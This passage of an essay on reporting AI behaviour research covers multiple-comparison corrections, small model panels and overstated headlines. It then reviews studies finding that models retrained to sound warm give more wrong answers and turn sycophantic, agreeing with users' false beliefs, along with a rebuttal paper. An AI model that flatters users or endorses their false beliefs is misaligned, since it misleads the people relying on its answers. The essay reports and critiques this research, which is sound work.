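comparisons to choose from. At the 5% level, a comparison has one chance in 20 of looking significant when there is no real difference. If all eight models were identical, about $140 \times 0.05 = 7$ comparisons would still look significant. Seven is plenty for an article about which chatbot is the most neurotic, the most open and so on.

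The simplest correction divides the 5% by 140, so that only p-values below 0.00036 count. Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/140, the next smallest with 0.05/139, and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share among the findings. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/140$, and accepts that finding and every one with a smaller p-value. *evalci* can apply Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pair of models, including pairs that don't interest the user.

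A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the researchers count every comparison they made. Someone who looks at 140 differences and writes up the most striking one has made 140 comparisons, even if the article mentions only one.

Small panels of models also raise the risk of false positives. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false positives 8 to 12% of the time when the analysis treats each model as one unit. This matters a great deal for claims about groups of models. The Würzburg release compared two commercial models with two open-source ones, and the blog that compared Chinese with American models had 12 altogether.

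### Open answers and narrow claims

Researchers and bloggers should publish the prompts and the raw answers. ModelCompare's experiment was small and its prompt was loaded, but the site printed every answer, so anyone could check its count. A table of averages can hide simulated runs like the ones Bernard caught.

Once researchers publish a test's questions, developers can train the next model on them, so the test may soon measure how well a model has learned those questions. Researchers could hold back some of the questions, or release everything after the comparison is out. Keeping the prompt secret is a poor solution, because the wording of a prompt like ModelCompare's may account for most of the result.

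The last standard is that a claim should cover only the conditions tested. Gemini defected almost every time in matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round, but "Gemini is ruthless" extends that finding to every other situation, including the matches in which it mostly cooperated. Under the AERA, APA and NCME standards, test developers should warn people against likely interpretations of the scores that nobody has checked. Press offices could do the same. For the Luxembourg study, it would have been enough to say that the scores do not show which chatbot is more anxious in ordinary use.

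### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

An experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute, which *Nature* published in April, comes closer to these standards than most of the cases. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version instead of ranking brands.

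For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers took 1,617 conversations that users had shared, containing 3,667 replies by ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer tone, with empathy, reassurance and the manner of "a trusted friend", while preserving its meaning and facts and using no emojis. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

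Both versions of each model answered the same questions in free text. The original versions were wrong 4 to 35% of the time, depending on the task, and the warm versions were wrong more often in all four tasks.

| Questions | Rise in wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

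The rise averaged 7.43 points after controlling for task and model. It was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in error rate only to 6.99 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a *cold* style, direct and emotionally neutral. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so training on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

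The study names the model versions it tested, measures behaviour, checks its LLM judge against human annotations of 470 outputs, corrects for multiple comparisons and publishes its data. Its title also became more careful between the preprint, where warmth "makes" models less reliable, and *Nature*, where it "can reduce" their accuracy.

### How the Oxford numbers travelled

The study was well designed, but its figures still caused confusion. The abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than any of the four task averages. Some models may reach these values under certain conditions, but a reader of the abstract would take them for the typical result.

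The institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changed the abstract's unit from percentage points to per cent, reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". A rise from 10 to 16 wrong answers in a hundred is 6 percentage points, but 60% more mistakes. The average relative increase in the paper was 60.3%, so 10 to 30 is too low for the average in per cent. It is also too high for the average in percentage points. The University of Oxford's piece with the same headline kept percentage points.

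The headline on both releases suggests that someone compared friendly and unfriendly chatbots on the market. "Chatbots retrained to sound friendlier make more mistakes" would have been accurate. Neuroscience News' *"Warm" AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* describes the errors as lies. Lying requires knowing that a statement is false and intending to deceive, but the researchers only counted wrong answers. The BBC's "The friendlier the AI chatbot the more inaccurate it is, study suggests", which appears in the press list on Oxford Internet Institute's *Sofia Hafner* page, implies that accuracy falls steadily as friendliness increases, although the main comparison was between two versions of each model. Mashable's headline on the same list says that friendly chatbots "may be less accurate", which is hard to fault.

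### What the experiment leaves open

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. Companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. The questions had clear right answers, unlike much of what people discuss with a companion chatbot. None of the models was recent by the time the paper appeared. The study also used GPT-4o as the rewriter of the training data, the judge and one of the models tested, which makes the human check on the judge especially useful.

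In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious challenge. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argue that the damage comes from retraining on conversations that look nothing like the test questions. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained three models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The table shows their average scores (higher is better) on the four benchmarks that both teams used, although the teams scored them differently.

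| Model | Before retraining | Retrained on original replies | Retrained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On average, the warm versions did no worse than the versions trained without a change of tone. If Oxford's warm models had lost accuracy in the same way, warmth would not be the cause.

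But the Oxford team's cold models had also trained on the shared conversations, and they kept their accuracy. The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. At least two of Shi and colleagues' models are small, with 8 billion parameters, and their training set was about ten times as large as Oxford's. The Oxford team ran the cold control only on its larger models. These did not include Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams retrained and which was the one model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment. Retraining of any kind may damage small models, while tone may matter more in larger ones. Repeating the Oxford experiment with unaltered replies on all five models would test this directly.

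Warmth also accounts for some of the harm in Shi and colleagues' own data. When they trained the models on material that resembled the test questions, most of the losses disappeared, but warm training still lowered scores on the honesty benchmark MASK in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.23. Models trained to adapt their tone to the subject scored better on MASK than the warm ones every time. The abstract's claim that "Warmth is not the root cause" is therefore too strong for at least this benchmark.

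Evidence from prompts mostly points the same way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters of varying agreeableness, and nine of the 13 models were more sycophantic when the character was more agreeable. A reporter could fairly write that making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate, and that researchers disagree about how much of that loss in accuracy the warmth causes.

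### Three headlines rewritten

The same approach works for headlines from the earlier cases.

| Published headline | Headline that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns" | "AI models that reason first share less in games" |
| "Can AI feel distress?" | "Three chatbots describe distress when cast as therapy patients" |
| "Every AI model has the same 'controversial' take on humans" | "Told to be controversial, 12 AI models call humans conformists" |

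The first rewrite replaces a trait with what the Carnegie Mellon researchers counted, and drops the claim about learning, which nobody observed. The second replaces a question that the experiment couldn't answer with the condition under which the chatbots wrote about distress. After the July revision, an editor could have run an even better story, that the models reported anxiety to a therapist but almost none to a neutral interviewer. The third includes the number of models and the fact that somebody had asked them to be controversial. It remains accurate under the stricter count of the answers, in which all 12 models still expressed the view at least once.

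Headlines can meet these standards and still be readable, because the nine standards apply mostly to the study and the article. The headline only has to avoid claiming more than the study and the article support. The three published headlines average about seven words, and the rewrites about nine. The version numbers, the date and the number of runs fit into the article's first two paragraphs.

Careful wording may still attract fewer readers. "Can AI feel distress?" is a good hook, and none of the studies here measured clicks. The nearest evidence is from health news, where Adams and colleagues found that carefully worded press releases got as much coverage as others. Some stories would disappear, such as one about two chatbots that differ by a tenth of a point on a single scale, but readers would lose little.

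Reporters on a deadline can't check nine standards, but they can send the researchers four questions. Which version did you test, and when? What exactly did you ask it? Did the result change when you asked differently? How does the difference you found compare with the difference between two tests of the same model? A team that has run these checks can answer in a short email. If the researchers can't answer the last two questions, the article can still report what the models did in that one test, without describing their character.
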